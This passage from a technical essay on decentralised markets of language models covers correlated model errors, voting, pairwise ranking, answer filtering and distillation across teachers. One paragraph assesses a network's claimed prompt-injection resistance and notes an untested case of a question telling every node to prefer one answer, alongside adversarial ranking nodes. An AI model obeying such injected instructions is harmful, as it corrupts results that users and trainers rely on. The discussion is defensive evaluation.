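$$10(0.7^3)(0.3^2) + 5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 0.7^5 = 0.837.$$

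Now suppose 60% of the time all five share one draw, so they are all right or all wrong together. The majority's accuracy falls to $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.837$, or 75.5%. More generators of the same kind would help only a little, because even an unlimited number would reach just 82%.

A cautious trainer might keep only the questions on which all five generators agree. If the generators were independent, 98.6% of the unanimous answers would be right, but with the shared draws only 73% would be, which is barely better than asking one generator.

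A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into an effective number of votes. For $k$ voters whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

In the example the correlation is 0.6, so five generators are worth about 1.5 independent votes. Adding more generators cannot raise this above $1/0.6$, or about 1.7.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best model beat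 the majority vote by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%.

Cleverer voting did not help much. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% on the first dataset. Kohli tried giving accurate models more weight and using a standard algorithm to estimate each voter's reliability. Even with access to the right answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and independent voting.

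Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of the models' shared "errors" are probably defensible readings. But *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found similar or higher correlations on questions with clear answers: 0.38 among 15 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and 0.53 among 67 models on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

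Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on the questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random. Agreement above chance is not surprising, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. It still makes voting less reliable, because the wrong votes gather on one option and can outnumber the right ones.

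Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their wrong answers. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A contest that makes every generator more accurate may therefore also reduce how much each extra generator adds to a vote.

In the study, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they have no publicly stated connection. A trainer in a market could compare accounts in the same way to find those that run one model under different names.

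In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which would make the three together about as useful as 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation among people is usually 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because an unexpected event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

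### How much a varied set of generators can help

Choosing models from different families is an obvious remedy, but it may do less than the lower correlation suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate of false agreement is

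$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With both error rates at 25% and a correlation of 0.36, the two models agree on 13% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 11%. Halving both error rates instead reduces it to 5.5%.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice, using probes (small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true). Pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them.

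They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing any answers. The tester asks two models separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake on one of them. The test misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. A validator could still mix such pairs of opposing claims into its ordinary questions with little extra work.

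Chen gives a simple limit on voting or choosing among models. If all the models fail together on a fraction $\beta$ of questions, a method that picks one of their answers can be right at most $1-\beta$ of the time. On MATH-500, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. The best single model was right 83.6% of the time, so picking a correct answer whenever any model gave one would add about 11 percentage points. Estimating the shared failure rate from correlations between pairs of models gives only about 2%, which is too low because pairwise correlations do not capture problems that are hard for the whole group.

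Most of those 11 points are difficult to obtain. In a smaller test with 15 models, Chen trained a program to choose which model should answer each question. It achieved only 9% of the gain that perfect choice would have given, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Three stronger versions gained nothing. Voting was often harmful. Across all 455 possible teams of three, the majority answer was on average 10 points less accurate than the team's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones.

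Multiple-choice tests overstate how many questions a group of models can answer, because with dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model will usually pick the right option by luck. Chen tested models on the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. There were 10 questions that every model got wrong without the options, but almost none that every model got wrong with them. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian study, at least one model answered correctly, and luck probably accounts for some of that too.

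These comparisons are a little unfair to voting, since the researchers identified the best model after seeing the results. But a trainer can usually make a decent guess about which generator is best, because a market already scores its generators on many questions. Voting is most useful when several generators are about equally good and there is no easy way to check an answer.

### Ranking answers by pairwise comparison

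Ranking works on answers that a program cannot match, including essays and long explanations. It requires judges that can tell which of two answers is better, and a way to combine their verdicts. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer $i$ a positive quality score $\pi_i$ and assumes that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

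Suppose the judges prefer answer A to answer B two times out of three, and B to C three times out of four. The odds are 2 to 1 and 3 to 1, so under the model the odds that A is preferred to C are 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%, even if nobody has compared them directly. With more answers, the verdicts are rarely this consistent, and some judges will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Fitting the model then means finding the scores that make the whole set of verdicts most probable.

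In *Fortytwo*, Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025) built a decentralised network around this method. Each participant, called a node, answers the question and then compares pairs of other nodes' answers. For $N$ answers, a node makes up to $3N$ comparisons and writes 50 to 100 tokens of reasoning for each. The state of a blockchain determines which pairs a node gets, so the node cannot choose them.

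The comparisons do not count equally. Each node has a reputation $R_a$, which multiplies its contribution to the quantity that the final scores must maximise:

$$\sum_a R_a \sum_{(i,j)} \left[ y_{ij}^{(a)} \ln \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j} + \left(1-y_{ij}^{(a)}\right) \ln \frac{\pi_j}{\pi_i+\pi_j} \right].$$

Here $y_{ij}^{(a)}$ is 1 if node $a$ preferred answer $i$ to answer $j$, and 0 otherwise. A node with a reputation of 0.9 counts three times as much as one with 0.3. Reputation rises when a node's answers win and when its comparisons agree with the final ranking. Rewarding this agreement gives nodes a reason to judge carefully, but it also penalises a node that is right when most of the others are wrong. New nodes must pass tests with known answers, and nodes whose reputation falls too far must retake them. This limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

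On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Larin and colleagues report 85.90% accuracy, against 68.69% for a majority vote of the same models, a difference of about 34 questions. The network had 35 nodes but only three different models (GLM 4.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 235B), some sampled with more randomness than others. The result is good evidence that comparing answers can be more accurate than majority voting, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a large and varied market of models would add.

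The researchers' own ablation tests of the network, which removed one component at a time, suggest that written reasoning matters more than reputation weights. The full system scored 84.9% in these tests, slightly below the headline figure. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points without reputation weights, 2.5 with a single model doing all the judging, and 5.3 without written reasoning. With 198 questions, the standard error of one score is about 2.5 points, so the first two drops could easily be noise. Removing the variation in sampling had the largest effect, lowering accuracy by 9.1 points to 75.8%.

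Larin and colleagues also claim resistance to prompt injection, in which somebody hides hostile instructions in a model's input. But their test only added irrelevant remarks, such as one about a hungry cat on the roof, and changed the letters that label the options. The network's accuracy fell by 0.12 points. They report an average fall of 6.2 points for five single models, though the scores in their table give 5.6, and two of the five lost only 1.2. The test shows that the network copes well with distraction, but not how it would respond to a question that told every node to prefer a particular answer.

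In a separate test, some nodes gave random or deliberately bad rankings. Accuracy stayed above 70% when up to 30% of nodes did this, although an ordinary majority vote achieved close to 70% with no such nodes. To defend against duplicate identities, the network reduces the influence of nodes that rank each other highly too often. The evidence for this defence comes from simulations, in which attacks lost money if joining was expensive enough. The rule may also penalise honest operators running the same model, since they might prefer each other's answers too.

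The whole process costs about 40 times as much as one model's answer. Generating the answers accounts for 35 of that, and ranking them for the other 5. This is expensive for a customer who wants a quick reply, but more reasonable for training data, because the trainer pays for an answer once and the student can use it many times. In October 2025, Fortytwo published a report on its Rust model, which it trained on peer-ranked answers.

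### Merging answers, and whether to mix models

A merging model reads several answers and writes a new one. It can take a correct first step from one answer and a correct conclusion from another, so Chen's limit on choosing among existing answers does not apply. However, the merging model then writes all of the training text. The student learns that model's style and some of its mistakes, and the trainer can no longer trace a claim to the generator that made it.

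*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) made this approach popular. Six open models each answered a prompt, later layers of models answered it again with the earlier answers as input, and a final model merged the results. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's replies with reference replies, the three-layer version won 65.1% of comparisons, while WizardLM-2-8x22B, one of the models in the mixture, won 51.3% on its own.

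In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the gain came from mixing different models or just from having several answers to merge. They tested this with Self-MoA, which merges six samples from WizardLM alone. It won 65.7% of the time, against 59.1% for a two-layer mixture of all six models. The mixture was at a disadvantage because the other five models individually won only 25% to 44% of the time.

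They then varied the quality and the diversity of the answers separately. Both helped, but quality had the larger effect on all three benchmarks, 1.4 times that of diversity on general knowledge and 3.2 times on predicting what code does. On a combined test of knowledge, code and mathematics, the best mixture scored 60.0% and repeated samples from the best all-round model scored 59.7%. Repeated samples from the best specialist in each subject scored 62.7%. This favours a market of subnets, where each subnet has its own task and the trainer knows which subject a question belongs to.

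Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results on mixing. A varied team has a lower average than its best member but sometimes produces a better answer than that member would. Let $\mu$ be the average quality of the best model's answers, $M$ the average for the team, and $O$ the average for the best answer in each set. If $s$ runs from 0 for choosing at random to 1 for choosing perfectly, the team wins only when

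$$s > \frac{\mu - M}{O - M}.$$

If the best model scores 0.8, the team averages 0.7, and always picking the best answer would score 0.9, the selector must close at least half the gap between random and perfect selection to match the best model. If weaker members lower the average to 0.5, it must close at least three quarters of the gap.

The researchers tested this on 42 tasks with a team of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three judges compared each result with a single answer from Opus, so a score of 0.50 means no improvement. The same judges had selected and scored the answers, so the researchers repeated the scoring with independent judges.

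| Answers and method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, judges select one | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Three models, majority vote | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Three models, merged into one answer | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Three samples of Opus, judges select one | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Selecting from the varied team still did better with independent judges, but by a much smaller margin. Merging may have done poorly because Claude Sonnet, a smaller model in the same family as Opus, did it in a single round and rewrote good answers into worse ones. Li and colleagues also used a weaker model to merge the answers than to write them, and got a large gain, so merging is not always harmful.

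When the models are about equally good, mixing their outputs seems to give a small advantage. Chen compared three samples from the best model with three answers from different models of similar accuracy. The mixed answers were 2.7 points more accurate on average, and the gain ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points depending on how Chen divided the samples. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

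Choosing models whose answers complement each other can work better than using an equal mixture. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) reports that this method scored 81.2% on CLadder, a test of causal reasoning, compared with 78.6% for the best single model and 75.7% for an equal mixture. The method drew answers only from a Gemini and a GPT model, neither of which was the best on its own. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that the quality of the answers matters more than the size of the model that merges them.

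All of these experiments measure the combined answers, not a student trained on them. Sampling one good model repeatedly may give better answers today, but the student then has a single teacher and cannot gain any knowledge from the samples that the teacher lacks. A trainer might therefore accept slightly worse answers for more variety, particularly if a later check removes wrong answers.

### Keeping only what a verifier accepts

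With a verifier, the trainer can use a single correct proof or working program even if 255 other answers are wrong, so the generators don't need to agree. This makes verification the natural choice for code, mathematics and tasks with a known final state. ORO, for example, filtered its agents' trajectories before training a model on them.

Real checks make mistakes, and their effect depends heavily on how good the pool was to begin with. If a fraction $p$ of the answers is correct, and the check accepts a fraction $a$ of correct answers and $b$ of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

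$$\frac{ap}{ap + b(1-p)}.$$

A check that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones lifts a pool that is 30% correct to $0.27/0.34$, or 79%. A pool that is 5% correct reaches only $0.045/0.14$, or 32%, so about two thirds of the new training set would be wrong. The check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $a/b$, the ratio of the two acceptance rates, which is nine here, so odds of 1 to 19 improve only to 9 to 19.

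Making the check stricter usually helps more than making it accept more correct answers. A check that accepts only half of the correct answers but just 1% of the wrong ones has a ratio of 50, and it raises the share of correct answers in the 5% pool to 72%. A market with hundreds of generators can spare the correct answers it rejects. A trainer also has to know $b$ fairly precisely. If 10 of 100 answers known to be wrong passed the check, the estimate of $b$ would be 10%, with a standard error of 3 points. The filtered 5% pool would be 40% correct if the true rate were 7%, but only 27% correct if it were 13%.

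Applying a second check with the same error rates would lift the 5% pool from 32% to 81%, but only if the two checks make independent mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues found that two judges often accept the same false claims. Judges can also favour models related to themselves. A compiler and a judge work better together than two judges because they fail for different reasons.

A check that cannot separate right answers from wrong ones is useless, however many answers it processes. Chen showed this with a system in which a cheap model answers first and a check determines when to call an expensive one. With a good check, the system was 12.1 points more accurate than one that called the expensive model at random, at the same cost. When Chen added noise to the check until it was nearly random, the advantage fell to 1.2 points.

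An exact check of the final answer can still accept bad reasoning. Suppose 5% of generators can solve a four-option multiple-choice question and the rest guess. A quarter of the guesses will match the answer key, so $0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.25)$, or 17%, of the accepted trajectories contain a real solution. Asking for a written answer instead of a letter makes lucky matches much rarer.

### Removing duplicates and balancing difficulty

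The filtered set may still contain the same answer many times. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but two generators seldom write an identical long answer unless one has copied the other. The usual next step is to turn each answer into an embedding and remove any answer whose similarity to an earlier one exceeds a threshold.

Different models write very similar text. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models. For the 25 models they analysed most closely, the average similarity between two models' answers to the same prompt ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where answers to unrelated prompts score 0.1 to 0.2. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word. Repeated answers from a single model were usually even more similar, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

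However, a similarity threshold of 0.8 would be a poor guide to which answers to delete. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also exceeded 0.8, because answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. The risk of deleting a new idea grows with the size of the pool. If each comparison had an independent 20% chance of a false match, a new idea compared with five earlier answers would have a 67% chance of deletion.

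Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some answers are very common. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the replies compared it to a river. But the rest included comparisons to pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers, and prompts that asked for variety produced more of it. A trainer could keep a few of the river metaphors and all of the rarer ones, which would preserve the variety that the market had paid for.

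Deduplication can also destroy information that the student needs. In the example at the start of this section, the generators' answers were single words, and the student learned a probability of 0.7 by seeing one word more often than the other. Removing duplicates would leave one copy of each word, and the student would learn 0.5. For short answers, it is better to compare accounts' wrong answers to find those that run the same model, and give each group one share of the pool. The extra accounts add little new information, so this is reasonable for training, even if it would be unfair as a rule for pay.

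If the trainer keeps every correct answer, easy questions will dominate the training set. If 200 of 256 generators solve one question and 4 solve another, the first contributes fifty times as many examples. The trainer can limit the number of answers per question, drop some of the questions that nearly all generators solve, and send the hard ones to the generators again. The share of generators that solve a question is a convenient measure of its difficulty, but it is unreliable if most of them run the same model.

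Balancing the questions in this way makes the errors of an imperfect check matter more. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 55% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 5% correct. The check that accepts 90% of correct and 10% of wrong answers leaves a set that is 79% correct overall, but only 32% correct on the hard questions, which supply about a fifth of the accepted answers. Giving both halves equal weight in training lowers the overall figure to 62%. Leaving out the hard questions would avoid this, but the student would then train mainly on what most generators can already do, and the training data could become narrower over repeated cycles. The most reliable checks are usually best used on the hard questions, where a wrong answer is most likely to be accepted.

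## Training the student

Once the trainer has a filtered set of answers, the choice of training method depends largely on what data the generators provide. Some methods need only text, while others need the probabilities that the teacher assigns to its own text or to the student's.

### Learning from finished answers

Supervised fine-tuning shows the student a question $x$ and a selected answer $y$, and raises the probability of each token in the answer given the tokens before it. With $q$ for the student's probabilities, the loss is

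$$-\sum_t \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This works with any generator, including a closed commercial model, because it needs only text.

In the typical failure, which Arbos found on subnet 97, a student does well on a teacher's text but goes wrong when it has to continue its own. Suppose a student makes an error once in every thousand tokens. A 1,000-token answer then contains about one bad token on average if the student can recover from its errors, but about 368 if each error ruins everything after it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a proof that in the worst case the damage grows with the square of the answer's length. Song and Zheng also warn that a student can closely imitate a teacher's style and still lack its competence.

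Fine-tuning on selected answers ignores the rejected ones, which the market has already paid for. Preference training uses both. The most common version, direct preference optimisation, takes a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to the same question and minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{q(y^+)}{q_0(y^+)} - \beta \ln \frac{q(y^-)}{q_0(y^-)}\right).$$

Here $q_0$ is the student before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how close the student stays to $q_0$. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the change in an answer's log-probability as its quality score. The trainer needs the text of the answers and a judgement of which answer in each pair is better, and a network that ranks answers already produces both.

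The loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers. If training halves the probability of the good answer and cuts that of the bad one to a tenth, the gap grows by $\ln 5$, or 1.6, and the loss falls even though the student is now less likely to give the good answer. The student also learns whatever separates preferred answers from rejected ones, so if the judges prefer long answers, it learns to write long answers. If both answers come from other models, the student may learn to avoid mistakes it would never have made. SPIN, a method Song and Zheng describe, avoids this by using answers from the previous version of the student as the rejected ones.

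### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

A trainer who can see the teacher's probabilities can minimise the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions instead. *TokAlign* (2025) gave the student and teacher the same vocabulary and found that, with 235 million tokens of training data, matching the teacher's probabilities worked significantly better than fine-tuning on its text. But if the teacher wrote all the training text, the student still isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes.

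When a student is too small to match the teacher's whole distribution, the direction of the KL divergence affects which parts it matches. Forward KL, with the teacher's distribution first, penalises the student for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher, so the student spreads its probability widely. Reverse KL penalises it for producing outputs that are unlikely under the teacher, so it tends to concentrate on one group of likely outputs and neglect the others.

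The direction of the KL divergence matters even more with several teachers. Song and Zheng report that, for whole answers, forward KL leads to the ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities and reverse KL to a normalised geometric average. If a question has two possible answers, and one generator gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.45 but the normalised geometric average is only 0.09. Under reverse KL, one generator that gives the right answer a very low probability can therefore nearly eliminate it. When generators vary in quality, this is a good reason to prefer forward KL or to remove bad generators first.

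On-policy distillation lets the student write the answer and has the teacher grade each token. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, a common grade is

$$r_t = \ln \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Training makes the token more likely if the grade is positive and less likely if the grade is negative. On average over the student's own text, this reduces the reverse KL divergence. The student now gets corrections at the positions it reaches by itself.

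However, a negative grade doesn't identify a better token. The update raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to the probability the student already gives them, so the score of a token at 0.1 rises a hundred times as much as that of one at 0.001, even if the teacher strongly prefers the second. Showing the student the teacher's top few choices helps. Training can also make whole answers worse. In one early method, the student learned to write short, repetitive or meaningless replies while reverse KL kept falling, unless the trainer mixed in text from the teacher and corrected for length.

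The teacher may also give poor guidance on text it would never have written. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) examined problems that the student got wrong and a teacher with extra information got right. When the teacher had to continue from the student's faulty reasoning, its chance of reaching the right answer fell as that reasoning got longer. So the teacher's grades are probably more useful near the start of an answer than near the end.

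On-policy distillation is the hardest method to use in a market because it needs a teacher to grade the student's text throughout training, and subnets that pay for answers give generators no reason to do this. The trainer can approximate it with text alone by asking a teacher to continue the student's unfinished answers. Another option is to train a separate model to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and reward the student when that model misclassifies its answers as the teacher's. Both methods train on the student's own writing, but neither recovers the teacher's probability for each token.

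### What different tokenisers prevent

Most markets with different models supply only text, because few operators will reveal their models' probabilities. The probabilities also take up much more space than the text. With a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, like that of Distil's first teacher, a 512-token answer needs about 254 megabytes of probabilities at two bytes each, but perhaps two kilobytes of text. Sending only the 20 highest probabilities for each token solves the size problem, but the trainer still cannot check them without access to the model.

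Even complete and honestly reported probabilities are hard to use if the teacher and student split text differently. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "algorithm", which one tokeniser might split into "al", "go" and "rithm" and another into "alg" and "orithm". If the student uses the first split, it has to choose "go" after writing "al", but the teacher never chooses a token at that point. The two vocabularies also contain different tokens, so the KL formula has no common list of tokens to sum over.

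One early solution was to sort each model's probabilities from largest to smallest and match them by rank. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) points out that this discards which token each probability belongs to. If the teacher gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, a student that gives "cat" 0.3 and "dog" 0.7 still gets a perfect score.

Matching only the tokens that both vocabularies contain avoids that mistake but ignores all other tokens. *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge et al., 2026) found that this can suppress tokens essential to a task. Its method instead uses a table that maps tokens between the vocabularies. The table is first built from the tokens' spelling and can be adjusted during training. In all four teacher-student pairs, the method had the highest average accuracy of those compared. Using teachers with complementary strengths added 1.30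 points.

Other methods work with bytes, the units from which all tokens are built. If the teacher gives "alg" a probability of 0.5 and "also" 0.2, and "al" is the longest student token that begins either one, the student's target for "al" is 0.7. This is more faithful to the teacher, but in one coding experiment that Song and Zheng describe, it ruined the student's indentation until the researchers excluded whitespace. An exact conversion is possible when the student's vocabulary is a subset of the teacher's, according to *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025). Covering more of the text isn't always better. In a comparison that Song and Zheng cite, matching only shared tokens worked better than also matching scores for longer stretches of text, in all three pairs of models.

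All of these methods require the teacher's probabilities, so a trainer who buys answers from secret models can't use them. They are more useful on subnets that publish the competing models, such as 97 and 120, because a trainer can download the models and compute any probabilities, including those the models assign to the student's own text.

### When a better teacher produces a worse student

The obvious teacher is the generator with the highest score, but a small student may learn more from a weaker one. The largest controlled study of this is by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text, matching full probabilities. For a student with $N_S$ parameters that trains on $D_S$ tokens from a teacher with loss $L_T$, they fitted the formula

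$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

$\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of data, and the other letters are positive constants. The second term is the student's shortfall from its teacher, which shrinks when the student is larger or trains for longer. As the teacher improves, $L_T$ falls but the shortfall grows, eventually faster than $L_T$ falls.

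The teacher with the lowest loss does not always produce the best student. In an invented example, a student comes within 0.1 of a teacher with a loss of 2.6, within 0.2 of one at 2.3, and within 0.6 of one at 2.0. The students' losses are then 2.7, 2.5 and 2.6, so the middle teacher is best. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss. The gap between teacher and student is therefore a difference in learning ability, and training the same student for longer can make a stronger teacher worthwhile.

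The formula predicted the students' losses to within about 1%. Because its second term is always positive, it cannot predict a student that beats its teacher, though Busbridge and colleagues observed some that did.

They also compared distillation with ordinary training on the original data, which always caught up given enough data or computation. Distillation was more efficient only when data or computation was limited and the teacher already existed or had other uses. A market fits these conditions fairly well, because its operators already have their models and the purchased answers are few by the standards of pretraining.

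These results concern predicting web text from a teacher's full probabilities, but most markets sell only text. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) cautions that such results don't automatically apply to training on written reasoning, although earlier experiments found the same effect there.

Later tests found that size is a poor guide for choosing a teacher. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), students of the largest teachers scored 45.7 on average. Choosing teachers by how well 200 sample trajectories suited the student raised the average, nearly to what the best possible choice would give. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) uses a method that takes even less work, measuring the student's loss on each candidate's rephrasing of the same problems. The teachers whose rephrasings were easiest for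 the student to predict produced the best students.

That test is unreliable for complete reasoning traces. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) compared long answers from several teachers and found that the student's probability for the whole answer pointed to the wrong teacher, while scoring individual steps pointed to the right one. Other 2026 work, cited in *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026), found that a good teacher must both reason in a way compatible with the student and have abilities the student lacks.

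These tests are easy to run in a market, where many teachers at different levels are available and a few hundred answers from each cost little. *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) notes that the best teacher can change as the student learns, so the trainer may have to repeat the tests.

### When the student can beat its teachers

Leaving out the worst generators is enough for a student to beat the pool's average, but beating the best generator is harder. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that a student can't do this by imitation alone if every teacher answers the same questions equally often, because the student's expected score is then the teachers' average.

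The student can escape this limit if it samples at a low temperature (a setting that controls randomness), because it then gives its most probable answer, which is in effect a vote among the teachers. Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, with models of 50 million parameters that learned only from human games. The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at around 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers attribute to less variety in its data.

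*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of voting with invented facts, so that each teacher's errors were known exactly. Each simulated teacher had only 20% of the facts right and made independent random errors about the rest. A student trained on the outputs of 100 teachers answered over 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature, but only about 20% with ordinary sampling. Real language models share many of their errors, so voting is probably the least dependable way for a student to beat the best generator in a market.

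Complementary skills are more promising. Suppose one generator is right 90% of the time on law and 50% on cryptography, and another has the opposite scores. Each averages 70%. If both supply equal amounts of text on both subjects, a student that imitates them also gets 70%. If each supplies 80% of the text on its own subject, the student gets $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5$, or 82%, without any voting. For two teachers $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues proved that the student can beat both only if

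$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r$ is a teacher's expected score on question $x$ and $g$ is its share of the training text for that question. In other words, the better teacher on a question has to supply more of the text. In their experiments, experts who each knew just 1% or 10% of the facts could produce a nearly perfect student, if there were enough of them and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

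A subnet that sends every question to every generator removes this advantage, because the generators supply equal amounts of text whether or not they know the subject. The trainer has to restore the advantage by weighting generators differently for each subject or filtering out wrong answers.

A verifier selects correct answers question by question, so if two generators each solve a different half of the training problems, the student gets a solution to every problem. The student still has to learn methods that work on new problems, and whether it does depends on its size and training. Song and Zheng describe experiments that combined a teacher's grades with a verifier's rewards. Some students beat teachers of their own size, and some beat a group of teachers, but a student of a different size from its teacher still did worse than the teacher. In another method with several teachers, accepting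 all of them without checking could leave the student worse than before training. Even with checking, one student's overall score didn't improve.

Most ambitiously, the student might combine facts that no single teacher knew together. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that required one fact from each of two experts. A model with a billion parameters got 34% right, against 20% for simple guessing rules, and rewording the facts raised its score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60%. A market therefore has good reason to collect full trajectories, since a final answer alone doesn't show the student how to join two facts.

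### Gensyn's experiment with shared answers

Models can also exchange answers while they are still learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Gensyn, which builds a decentralised network for machine learning, developed SAPO, a method in which models share their attempts as plain text. Amico, Andrade and colleagues tested it in *Sharing is Caring* (2025) with eight copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, over 2,000 rounds.

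The tasks included arithmetic, logic and calendar puzzles that a program could check. In each round, every model trained on eight questions with eight attempts at each. Without sharing, each model used only its own questions and attempts. In the other runs, it replaced some of its questions with ones that other models had attempted, and trained on those models' attempts. The total reward is the sum over all models and rounds.

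| Own questions | Borrowed questions | Total reward | Gain over no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 561.79 | none |
| 6 | 2 | 854.43 | 52% |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093.31 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 945.87 | 68% |

Borrowing half the questions nearly doubled the cumulative reward. A model that learns sooner accumulates more reward even if it ends up no better, but the two runs with the most borrowing also reached higher peaks than the run without sharing.

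The models that borrowed six questions out of eight were unstable, and their reward swung widely as they learned and then forgot. Amico and colleagues suggest that good models were learning from worse models' answers, and that the models were taking too much from the shared pool and adding too little. In that run, eight models contributed 16 questions a round and borrowed 48 times, so each question was borrowed three times on average. With an even split, they contributed 32 and borrowed 32 times. Heavy reuse would push all the models in the same direction, so one round of bad examples could set back the whole group.

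The experiment is weak evidence about a varied market, since all eight models started out identical. The comparison also favoured sharing. A model learns from differences between attempts at the same question, so it learns nothing if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. The sharing runs discarded such questions from the pool before borrowing, but the run without sharing kept them. If half of all questions are uninformative, a model that uses eight of its own each round has four useful ones, while a model that borrows half has six, two of its own and four borrowed. Some of the gain may come from this filter, and a fair comparison would let the isolated models generate extra questions and discard the useless ones too.

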